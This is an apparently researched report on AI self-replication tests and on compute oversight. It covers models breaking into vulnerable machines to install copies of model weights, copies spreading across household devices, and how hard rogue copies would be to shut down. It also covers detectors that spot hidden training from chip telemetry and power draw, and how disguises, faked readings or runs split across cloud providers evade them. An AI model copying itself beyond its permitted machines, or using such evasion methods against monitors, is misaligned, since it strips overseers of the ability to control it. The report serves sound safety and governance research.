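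UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. UK AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

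UK AISI doesn't give a separate score for identity checks in that report. A model can repeatedly fail one task and still have a good average, so the good results on money and compute don't necessarily mean the checks were easy to pass. The checks were also simplified, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do against a real bank's checks.

The models look stronger when the tests count whether they succeed at least once in several attempts. Air and colleagues cite a result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when it needed to succeed only once in ten attempts. Failed attempts aren't penalized in a test, but a cloud provider might well close an account after several failed identity checks.

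RepliBench also scores each skill separately, while a real copy would need all of them in sequence. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a study in which an AI agent found a weakness in about 80% of cases, exploited it in about 53% of those, and then copied itself in 88%, with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%, although two of the three steps look fairly reliable.

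### Whole copies in 2026

Air and colleagues tested the entire sequence in May 2026. Each model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the Qwen file is about 119 gigabytes, the smallest in the table above.

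| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The third column shows figures reported by Air and colleagues, and the fourth is calculated from their counts of runs. The two columns differ widely for models that often refused the task. Refusals offer limited protection, though, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to refuse less.

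The improvement within a year is striking, but the test conditions were easy. The researchers told the models to replicate, and each target had a single simple flaw and no other defenses. Success rates also fell as copies made further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first attempts, while its copies succeeded 9% of the time against a second target and 6% against a third. At those rates, the chance of three successes in a row, with one attempt at each, is about 1 in 1,000.

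However, an unnoticed copy can keep trying. At a 6% success rate, it would need about 17 attempts on average to make one new copy. In the 2-hour-41-minute test described earlier, each copy took a little under an hour. If failed attempts took as long, 17 attempts would take about 15 hours. Defenders would then have to remove a typical copy within that time to keep the number of copies from growing. They would have longer if the target machines were better protected, because fewer attempts would succeed.

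In an October test, Anthropic simulated a network of eight household devices and placed a self-copying AI program on one of them. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

Models small enough for cheap devices did worse. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with only 9 billion parameters got inference working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Based on how fast small models have been improving, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

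Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to using the result to predict what would happen on real home networks. They matter less for comparing models, because the small models failed under the same easy conditions.

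The companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies as test scores have risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally included it among the thresholds for requiring stricter protections. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

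### Would copies survive a search?

People who expect defenders to find the copies argue that a copy needs machines and, unless it steals them, an account and a way to pay. Either the bank or the cloud provider can cut it off, and the weak RepliBench scores for keeping access suggest that models in 2025 would have had trouble recovering.

Large models are also harder to copy. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't currently feasibly replicate itself because of the resources it would need. Other experts expected that transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Watkins worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

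The opposing argument is that defenders have to find every copy, because the model survives if they miss one. Zhou and Freeman point out that copies spread over household devices would have no central point to shut off. They expect the number of such copies to grow slowly, doubling over days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month. After 55 days, the time OpenAI took to block its test, there would be about 330,000.

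Defenders would have to shut down about a fifth of all running copies every day just to keep the number of copies from growing. They might manage this by fixing a weakness that many devices share, but probably not by tracking down devices one at a time. Many owners of TV boxes would never notice a problem or install a fix. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises making devices harder to infect but also preparing for a world where such copies are "here to stay".

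Much of this disagreement comes from people picturing different models. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the table needs at least 63 data-center chips, so investigators could ask a limited number of companies to look for it. A model that runs on TV boxes could be almost anywhere, but it is slower and much less capable. Investigators therefore have the best chance of finding the copies that could do the most harm, though this advantage shrinks as small models improve.

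A person helping the model can remove many of the obstacles in RepliBench by using a real identity and a bank account to pay for the machines. That person can also keep the weights on a disconnected drive, which no search of running computers would find. Investigators may therefore have to find the person as well as the copies.

### Who could order a shutdown

A lab can stop its own jobs, but even a fast system like OpenAI's Control Room can't stop a copy running on someone else's computers. A cloud provider can close accounts only on its own machines. Courts can order others to act, but the process is slow. Microsoft went to court about five months after it discovered the group that was reselling its customers' AI access. If the copy is on an infected TV box, the response may depend on the box's owner.

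It is unclear who could make all of these parties act together, especially across borders. Officials might also disagree about when to begin, since Somani and colleagues found that clear thresholds are lacking.

RAND ran an exercise, described in its report *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. They had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

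Participants most wanted to know who or what was behind the attack, since this would shape how other countries responded. The one-week delay was scripted but realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways a government could respond if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. It could disable electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shut down the global internet, or deploy specialized AI tools against the AI. Vermeer chose these options because one country could, in principle, use them quickly without waiting for others to agree.

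The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else, and an internet shutdown might not remove the copies. In Air and colleagues' tests, each finished copy ran entirely on its own machine. A shutdown could stop such copies from spreading, but they would still be there when the connection came back.

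## Telling AI training from other work by chip readings and power use

A copied model may need only a few chips, and its work looks like any other customer's. Training a large model is easier to spot because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks in a distinctive rhythm. A cloud provider or an outside inspector could look for that rhythm without reading the customer's code or data, a method called workload classification. Researchers published four tests of it between June and November 2026. Their detectors recognize training very well in the laboratory, but avoiding false alarms and making sure the readings can be trusted are harder.

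### Why training leaves a trace

A model answers a request with a forward pass, which sends data through its layers in one direction. Training also starts with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with the right answer and works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights, and the cycle repeats with new data.

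Training takes about three times as much computation and energy as inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that nobody can train a model without this extra work.

Total energy alone doesn't prove much, because a chip that answers three times as many requests uses as much energy as one that trains. The energy used per calculation also varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total power use puts only a weak limit on how much hidden computing a chip could have done.

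A snapshot of the chip's activity isn't enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much calculation a chip did for each byte it fetched from memory in 286 set-ups that involved no training. About 35% fell within the range typical of training.

Detectors therefore look at how the activity changes over time. On a single chip, the optimizer update stands out most, and inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the current dips briefly during the update in each cycle, compared with the passes around it, probably because the chip is moving data instead of calculating.

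Many chips training together produce much larger dips. They all calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, because none of them can start the next step until the others have finished. At each pause an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier power supplies. A large data center might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from real training runs, reports that the swings can be visible in the power draw of a rack, a data center and even the electricity grid. Inference requests arrive at different times, so nothing makes all the chips pause together.

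The trace also depends on the kind of model. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a detector built using only training runs of Llama language models. It recognized the training of Qwen, another family of language models, but the training of an image-recognition model looked quite different. A detector meant to catch all kinds of training therefore needs examples from many kinds of models.

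### Three places to take a reading

NVIDIA's chips constantly produce readings about their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, while a more detailed profiling tool that other researchers used makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

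The 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The detector was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of the runs it hadn't been trained on. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

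The detector was almost as accurate with 5 seconds of readings (98.15%) as with 30 seconds (98.21%). Rahman and Tajdari also left each of nine GPU models out of the detector's training data in turn, then tested the detector on the missing model. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for all nine, so a provider might not have to retrain the detector for each new chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that weren't in its training data. Sampling 10 million times a second wasn't necessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second.

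A meter could also sit where the power enters the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) had no recordings from a real data center, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* they simulated one, using a published model of how training draws power. The chips pause together, which makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second. This rhythm drifts because the slowest chip sets the pace, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network gets busy.

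To follow the drift, they borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second slices and measures how far each possible rhythm stands out from the others in its slice. It then looks for a path through the slices that stands out all the way and changes only gradually:

score = (total strength along the path − total change in rhythm) ÷ number of slices.

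The method raises an alarm if the best path scores higher than 99% of recordings without a large training run. With this 1% false-alarm rate, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training at every level of rhythm drift tested. A simpler method that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method caught only 33% of the training.

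In November, Kimpson (2026) again used a coil on one H200's power cable, this time to check whether the chip was doing only the work its operator had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*).

| Study | What it measured | Data | Training caught | False alarms | Observation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Nine readings from the chip | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.9% | 3.06% | 5 to 30 seconds |
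| Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | Current in one chip's cable | 930 recordings | 97% accuracy over three kinds of work | Part of the 3% of errors | 5 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues (October) | Power of a whole data center | Simulated | At least 96% | 1% | 5 minutes |
| Kimpson (November) | Current in one chip's cable | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | Median delay of 3 seconds |

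Measuring power at the building's meter takes the least equipment, but it can't show which customer is training. Many customers of an ordinary cloud data center train models legitimately, so an alarm there would be little evidence of unauthorized training. Kimpson and colleagues instead considered a site that its operator, under an international agreement, says runs only inference.

### When someone disguises the training

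All four studies also tested training disguised as other work. The most useful figures are for disguises that weren't used to develop the detector, since a real evader won't supply examples in advance.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 groups of disguises in five rounds, improving the detector after each one. The detector caught every case of the disguises it had already learned from. On unfamiliar disguises it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the tests included evaders who knew its inner workings. The worst result was 42.6%.

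The evaders with inside knowledge did best against the detector they had studied, fooling it up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari have released their detector so that others can look for weaknesses. That should improve it, but a provider that relied on it would probably want to train a private version.

The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguises that used several chips, even when they were unfamiliar. This is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips, and the traffic between them leaves its own trace. The low scores came from disguises on a single chip.

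In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the detector caught at least 99% of three unfamiliar disguises and 48–88% of a fourth. An extra rule that looks for the dip during the optimizer update raised the last figure to 98% or more. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the detector would catch an unfamiliar one. On recordings that hadn't been used to set the rule, it raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another.

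The four ways of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp measured reduced its speed by 28–69%. If those losses applied to the earlier example, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 40 to 94 days, leaving more time for someone to notice it.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. In 43 of these, their method still detected training from a single five-minute recording at least 95% of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the recordings, but in small-scale tests it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Another hid training in 55% of the recordings and needed 267% more compute.

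At the prices and speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million to $210 million in chip time, so the more effective disguise would add about $95 million to $195 million. These figures are rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured the penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether it is the same for a large one. A government might pay twice the price for a secret model, but it would also need to get the extra chips.

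### Ten real alerts among three hundred false ones

Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are hidden training and the rest involve no training at all. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates,

true alerts = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306.

When one job in 1,000 is training, only about one alert in 32 is real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, staff need 158 hours to check them all. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the runs that the detector called training really were, but that was because 62% of all the runs were training.

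False alerts would far outnumber true ones with or without a good disguise. If the detector caught only 42.6% of the hidden training, its worst result, staff would get about 4 true alerts instead of 10, and still 306 false ones.

Permitted training makes the problem worse. If 1,000 of the other jobs were legitimate training, the detector would correctly flag about 989 as training and wrongly flag about 275 of the remaining 8,990 jobs. With the 10 hidden runs, that makes about 1,274 alerts. No detector can remove the 989 alerts for permitted training, because the telemetry doesn't show who has permission.

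The provider can raise the confidence threshold at which the detector sends an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to do this to avoid bothering customers, while a regulator might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Either can change the threshold without retraining the detector.

The published rates are for 30-second stretches of readings, and a job that runs for a day contains 2,880 of them. If the detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of these stretches and each flag caused an alert, the job would cause about 88 false alerts a day. A practical system therefore has to combine results from many stretches before sending an alert.

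### Watching for longer

If errors were independent from one reading to the next, a harmless job would have only a 0.09% chance (0.0306²) of looking like training twice in a row. Requiring two positive readings would then reduce the 306 false alerts to about 9 and still catch nearly 98% of the hidden training.

Some errors are systematic, though. If a scientific simulation's pattern of activity resembles training, it will probably do so all day, and monitoring it for longer will only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong classification.

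Kimpson and colleagues worked out a way to combine the five-minute recordings from a whole day. For each recording, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high. They turn this into a factor,

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*),

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A recording that scores in the top 1% has a factor of 5, while a typical training-free recording has a factor of about 0.7 and pulls the total down. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000.

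Five recordings in a row at the top 1% level would set off the alarm after 25 minutes, since 5^5 is 3,125. Even the highest possible scores need two recordings, or 10 minutes, because Kimpson and colleagues compared each recording with 5,000 training-free ones, which limits its factor to about 35. The slower alarm has a much lower false-alarm rate, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

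Against the disguise that hid 73% of five-minute recordings, this method caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the remaining 13%. Against the disguise that needed 267% more compute, the method caught every run within six hours.

The method's target is a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% per run. If a detector for individual jobs had the same rate, the provider with 10,000 jobs would get about 10 false alerts instead of 306, and staff could easily check them all. Nobody has yet shown that such a detector can reach this rate.

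A day-long check is reasonable for a large training run, since a day is about 3% of the 29-day run and 14% of the 7-day run on the newest chips. But adapting an existing model may take only a few hours, so the job could finish before the check does.

### Comparing the work with a declaration

In Kimpson's November method, the operator declares in advance what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip's current while it does exactly that. A detector learns from these recordings alone and later flags anything that looks different, so the method doesn't require knowing what training looks like.

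The declared work was running a small language model, which meant reading prompts, generating text and sometimes sitting idle. The detector compared overlapping five-second windows with its recordings and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training among the inference, some as short as five seconds. The detector caught all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds.

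The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included little active work. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms during text generation, but with so little data the true rate for that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one every 8.8 hours per chip, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour.

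An alarm in this system means the work is undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs, the alarm was active 99.8% of the time, while a detector that looked only for training raised no alarm. The broader check could be useful inside a lab. It might have given ROME's developers a second clue, besides the firewall, that their agent was mining. However, ROME's chips were meant for training a model, and Kimpson didn't test the method on chips where training was the declared work.

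The method depends on good reference recordings. With recordings from a single day, a simplified version of the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When the recordings left out idle periods, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of idle time, a failure an inspector would notice immediately.

Other faults in the recordings are harder to notice. With one flawed reference, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its results looked like those of a working detector with nothing to find. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, repeat them over several days and regularly test the detector on work they know to be training.

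Declared schedules also record what the operator is allowed to do, which telemetry can't show. This suits a lab that knows its own jobs or a site under an international agreement, but it suits a public cloud much less well, because customers start new programs all the time and the provider would need recordings of each kind.

### Who controls the readings

A detector works only if the person being monitored cannot alter its readings. One kind of evader Rahman and Tajdari consider is a tenant, who controls the programs on a rented machine but not the provider's underlying system, so the provider can collect the readings itself. Their results apply most directly to this case, including when someone splits a run among several providers and each has to recognize its own part. The assumption that the tenant doesn't control the underlying system seems weaker when a customer rents a whole machine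 and chooses all the software on it.

The other evader owns the chips and wants to deceive an outside inspector. The owner's software could report false readings, and training the detector more wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari say the inspector would need protected hardware that delivers genuine readings, signatures showing that nobody altered them on the way, and a check that the monitoring software is the right version. Kimpson and colleagues say such protected hardware doesn't exist yet.

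In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that would still be useful if neither the chip nor the computer around it could be trusted. Small changes in how long calculations and memory access take can show that a chip is busy. These timing signals are meant to complement other checks.

An inspector's own probe avoids the problem of false readings, but somebody has to install it and keep the operator from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous monitoring on site. Their study and Kimpson's each used one probe to measure one chip, a ratio that would require 100,000 probes for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

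A single meter for the building is much easier to protect, but it relies on power swings that cause problems for electricity companies, and the industry is working to remove them. NVIDIA has added energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, which smooths the load and can reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. The design in *EasyRider* would spread power changes that now take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more.

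An operator could therefore erase the signal without meaning to. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If the equipment is inside the racks, as in NVIDIA's design, inspectors would need many meters close to the chips and would lose much of the advantage of measuring the whole building.

### From eight chips to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight chips in one machine, about a ten-thousandth of the 83,000 in a Meta cluster that Ardestani, Piga and colleagues describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari expect training on many machines to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this. The model in Kimpson's November study had 168 million parameters, and the largest models today have thousands of times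 more.

The selection of permitted work matters even more for false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's data didn't include inference for many users at once, a standard job for AI chips in the cloud. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models reading prompts but not generating text. A detector may misclassify a whole category of work that was missing from its training data.

Kimpson ran his own recordings through two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One wrongly labeled as training every window in which the model was reading prompts. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Kimpson's equipment sampled the current differently, which may explain some of the errors, but a detector would also encounter different equipment in practice.

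In the simulated data center, the detector could mistake other work with a regular rhythm for training. Kimpson and colleagues tested it on five loads that didn't train a model but rose and fell in a similar way, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three versions of the detector each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of these loads. Inspectors could keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each building, as astronomers do for interference in gravitational-wave detectors, but they would need access to the building to compile it.

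No cloud provider appears to have published results from running a detector like these on its customers' jobs. The false-alarm rate in a real cloud is therefore unknown and could be much higher or lower than 3.06%. A provider could measure it without new hardware by running a detector on telemetry from jobs whose purpose the customers have confirmed.

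## Training runs split between several cloud providers

A cloud provider that can recognize training on its own chips still can't see what the same customer runs elsewhere. A developer can therefore split a training run between providers and keep each part below the reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring, a term that comes from banking.

### Deposits below the limit

US banks have to report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day. Someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report. Splitting deposits for this purpose is unlawful even if the person uses several banks or spreads the deposits over several days, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), guidance from the US agency that collects banks' reports. A bank doesn't have to report a customer as suspicious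 just for making deposits slightly under $10,000. It also needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the limit.

Any compute threshold gives developers a reason to split a training run among providers to stay below it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends a threshold based on the total number of operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on the customer's bill. But each provider has only its own bills. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer splits a run of 1.2×10^26 equally among three providers. Each provider sees 4×10^25 operations, 40% of the threshold, and has nothing to report. Only the developer knows that the whole run is 20% over the threshold.

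Heim and colleagues think it is fairly easy to add up the parts of a training run split between one provider's data centers. They calculated that a developer using several providers would need more than ten to keep each part below a threshold, and doubted that anyone could find that many with enough chips without attracting attention. But the number depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. A run ten times the threshold would need more than ten providers, while one only slightly over it would need very few.

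### Adding up the parts

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch such a developer using records they mostly keep already. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can handle the largest training runs.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's data.
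- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- The developer is in a hurry and wants the model within about 18 months.

The last assumption makes the task easier. Seferis and Fist count the method as a success even if secret training remains possible, as long as the method forces the developer to take three years or more, because by then other models will have overtaken the secret one.

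The paper considers three kinds of evasion: running the parts one after another, running them at the same time, and disguising the work as something other than training. In the first of its method's two steps, each provider compares every job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. The provider excludes jobs below all three.

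For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 in this first step, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one training run. At the speeds and prices assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million.

The second step checks each customer separately. It adds up the computing used by the customer's possible training jobs that ran in sequence, and by those that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

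The speed limit matters most for a quick response because providers can see a run's speed from the first day. If they counted only operations already performed, the 1.2×10^26 run in the example would not pass the threshold until it was 83% complete. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a leading model would take at least three to four years to train. Completing 10^26 operations in three years would take about 2,600 H100s, so a customer using more than that could face an inspection almost immediately. Seferis and Fist also assume that customers tell the provider in advance how long they need the chips, which would let providers calculate the total operations before the work starts.

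### Where the method breaks down

Rahman and Tajdari object that the defense depends on each provider recognizing training on its own chips, and fails if tenants can disguise it as other work. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the first step sorts jobs mainly by size. Seferis and Fist note that disguising training can only add activity, so the training still needs as many operations as before.

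The method will also flag a lot of permitted work, including large inference jobs. Seferis and Fist accept this drawback because they expect only a few companies to pay for training at the largest scale. But the first step flags jobs that cost a hundredth as much as a run at the legal threshold, and many ordinary AI companies could probably afford such a job. If a provider tried to reduce inspections by identifying which large jobs were training, Rahman and Tajdari's objection would fully apply.

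Seferis and Fist acknowledge that if the parts of a run hardly need to communicate, the traffic between them won't reveal that they belong together. Detection would be harder still if many small parts could replace a few large ones. They suggest that providers might then need chips that can prove what work they did.

Two other problems could make the threshold itself less useful. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Removing the safety training from a powerful open-weight model also takes far too little compute to reach the threshold.

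A more basic weakness is that the method starts from a customer's identity. If the three accounts in the example belong to three companies, each company passes the check, even if one person controls them all. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting code numbers instead of legal names, but this works only if every provider gives the same customer the same code.

Banks have long had trouble identifying hidden owners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) describes how criminals use shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, to hide who controls the money. A 2021 law required companies to tell the US government who really owned them. In August 2026 the government permanently dropped that requirement for US companies and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted,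 according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). This will make it harder for a cloud provider to discover that two American customers have the same owner.

The assumption about fewer than ten providers is also too optimistic, because it includes only companies that could handle a whole run. Someone splitting a run can also use companies that could handle only part of it, and there are more of those.

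### What a split costs

At the prices assumed earlier, the three-provider run would still cost $125 million to $250 million in chip time, so each provider would have a customer spending over $40 million. Someone at the provider would probably talk to a customer that large before approving the account. The developer would need a convincing identity for each account, a source for the money, and staff to keep the parts of the run working together.

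Parts that run at the same time also have to exchange results over slower links than those inside a data center. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Making up for that takes 50% more chip time, so a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 43 days. Mandiant's 14-day median for noticing an intruder would then cover a third of the run instead of almost half. Epoch AI extrapolates that with 10,000 groups, the run would need six times the compute.

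Data transfer can be expensive too. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) mentions measurements of training across several continents in which transfer fees could exceed the cost of renting the machines.

### The penalty is shrinking

Seferis and Fist discussed experiments from 2023 and 2024 that used 32 chips and models with at most a billion parameters. This was about a thousandth of the scale of leading models, so they doubted that the results would carry over to much larger ones.

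Training across distant sites has since grown quickly. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that startups had already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. By December 2025, another group was training a model with 72 billion parameters. Newer methods often cut the communication between sites by a factor of 500. Kryś and colleagues conclude that splitting a run across sites in parallel has become much more feasible, but they don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

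Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this kind were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs overall, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that the groups behind them can get enough chips this decade.

But a legal threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The largest of these runs used about 6×10^23 operations. At 20-fold growth a year, they would pass 10^26 in about 1.7 years, in the second half of 2027. These projects are public and apparently not trying to hide, and many rely on volunteers or scattered machines. A developer renting from a few large data centers would have fewer technical problems and more need for secrecy.

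Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the trend continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also treats leading-scale training on scattered hardware as a real possibility. Kryś and colleagues point out that reducing communication doesn't reduce the compute required. The developer still needs all the chips, and someone is still billed for them.

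Seferis and Fist argue that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so one that does is suspicious. This warning sign is becoming less reliable as AI labs spread training over several sites, which they do partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

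### Getting rivals to compare records

Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share records, and providers have several reasons not to. They compete for the same customers, and a list of who rents how many chips would be valuable to a rival. Competition authorities are also already watching them, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites studies of the cloud market by authorities in France, the Netherlands and Japan. A provider's lawyers might well advise against giving competitors customer data unless a law protected companies that shared it.

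Cloud providers could send the records to a government body instead of showing them to rivals, but the US has no system for this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

Privacy law is a further obstacle. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that monitoring raises serious constitutional concerns in the US if it requires access to encrypted customer data. The totals and traffic volumes in Seferis and Fist's method are less intrusive, but the inspection that follows may not be, since an inspector may ask to see the code to determine whether a job is training.

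Resellers make the records harder to interpret. If a company rents chips in bulk and rents them out again, the original provider sees one large customer and may not know who is running each job. A proposed US law could lead to rules that require providers to verify end users as well as buyers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Providers abroad may not have to report. Seferis and Fist see this as the main difficulty, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and a body to run it. Without an agreement, a developer could place part of a run in a country that doesn't take part, and the computing recorded everywhere else would fall below the threshold.

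Someone who owns the chips doesn't appear in a cloud provider's records. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a government can control where exported chips first go but has no direct control over who gets them next.

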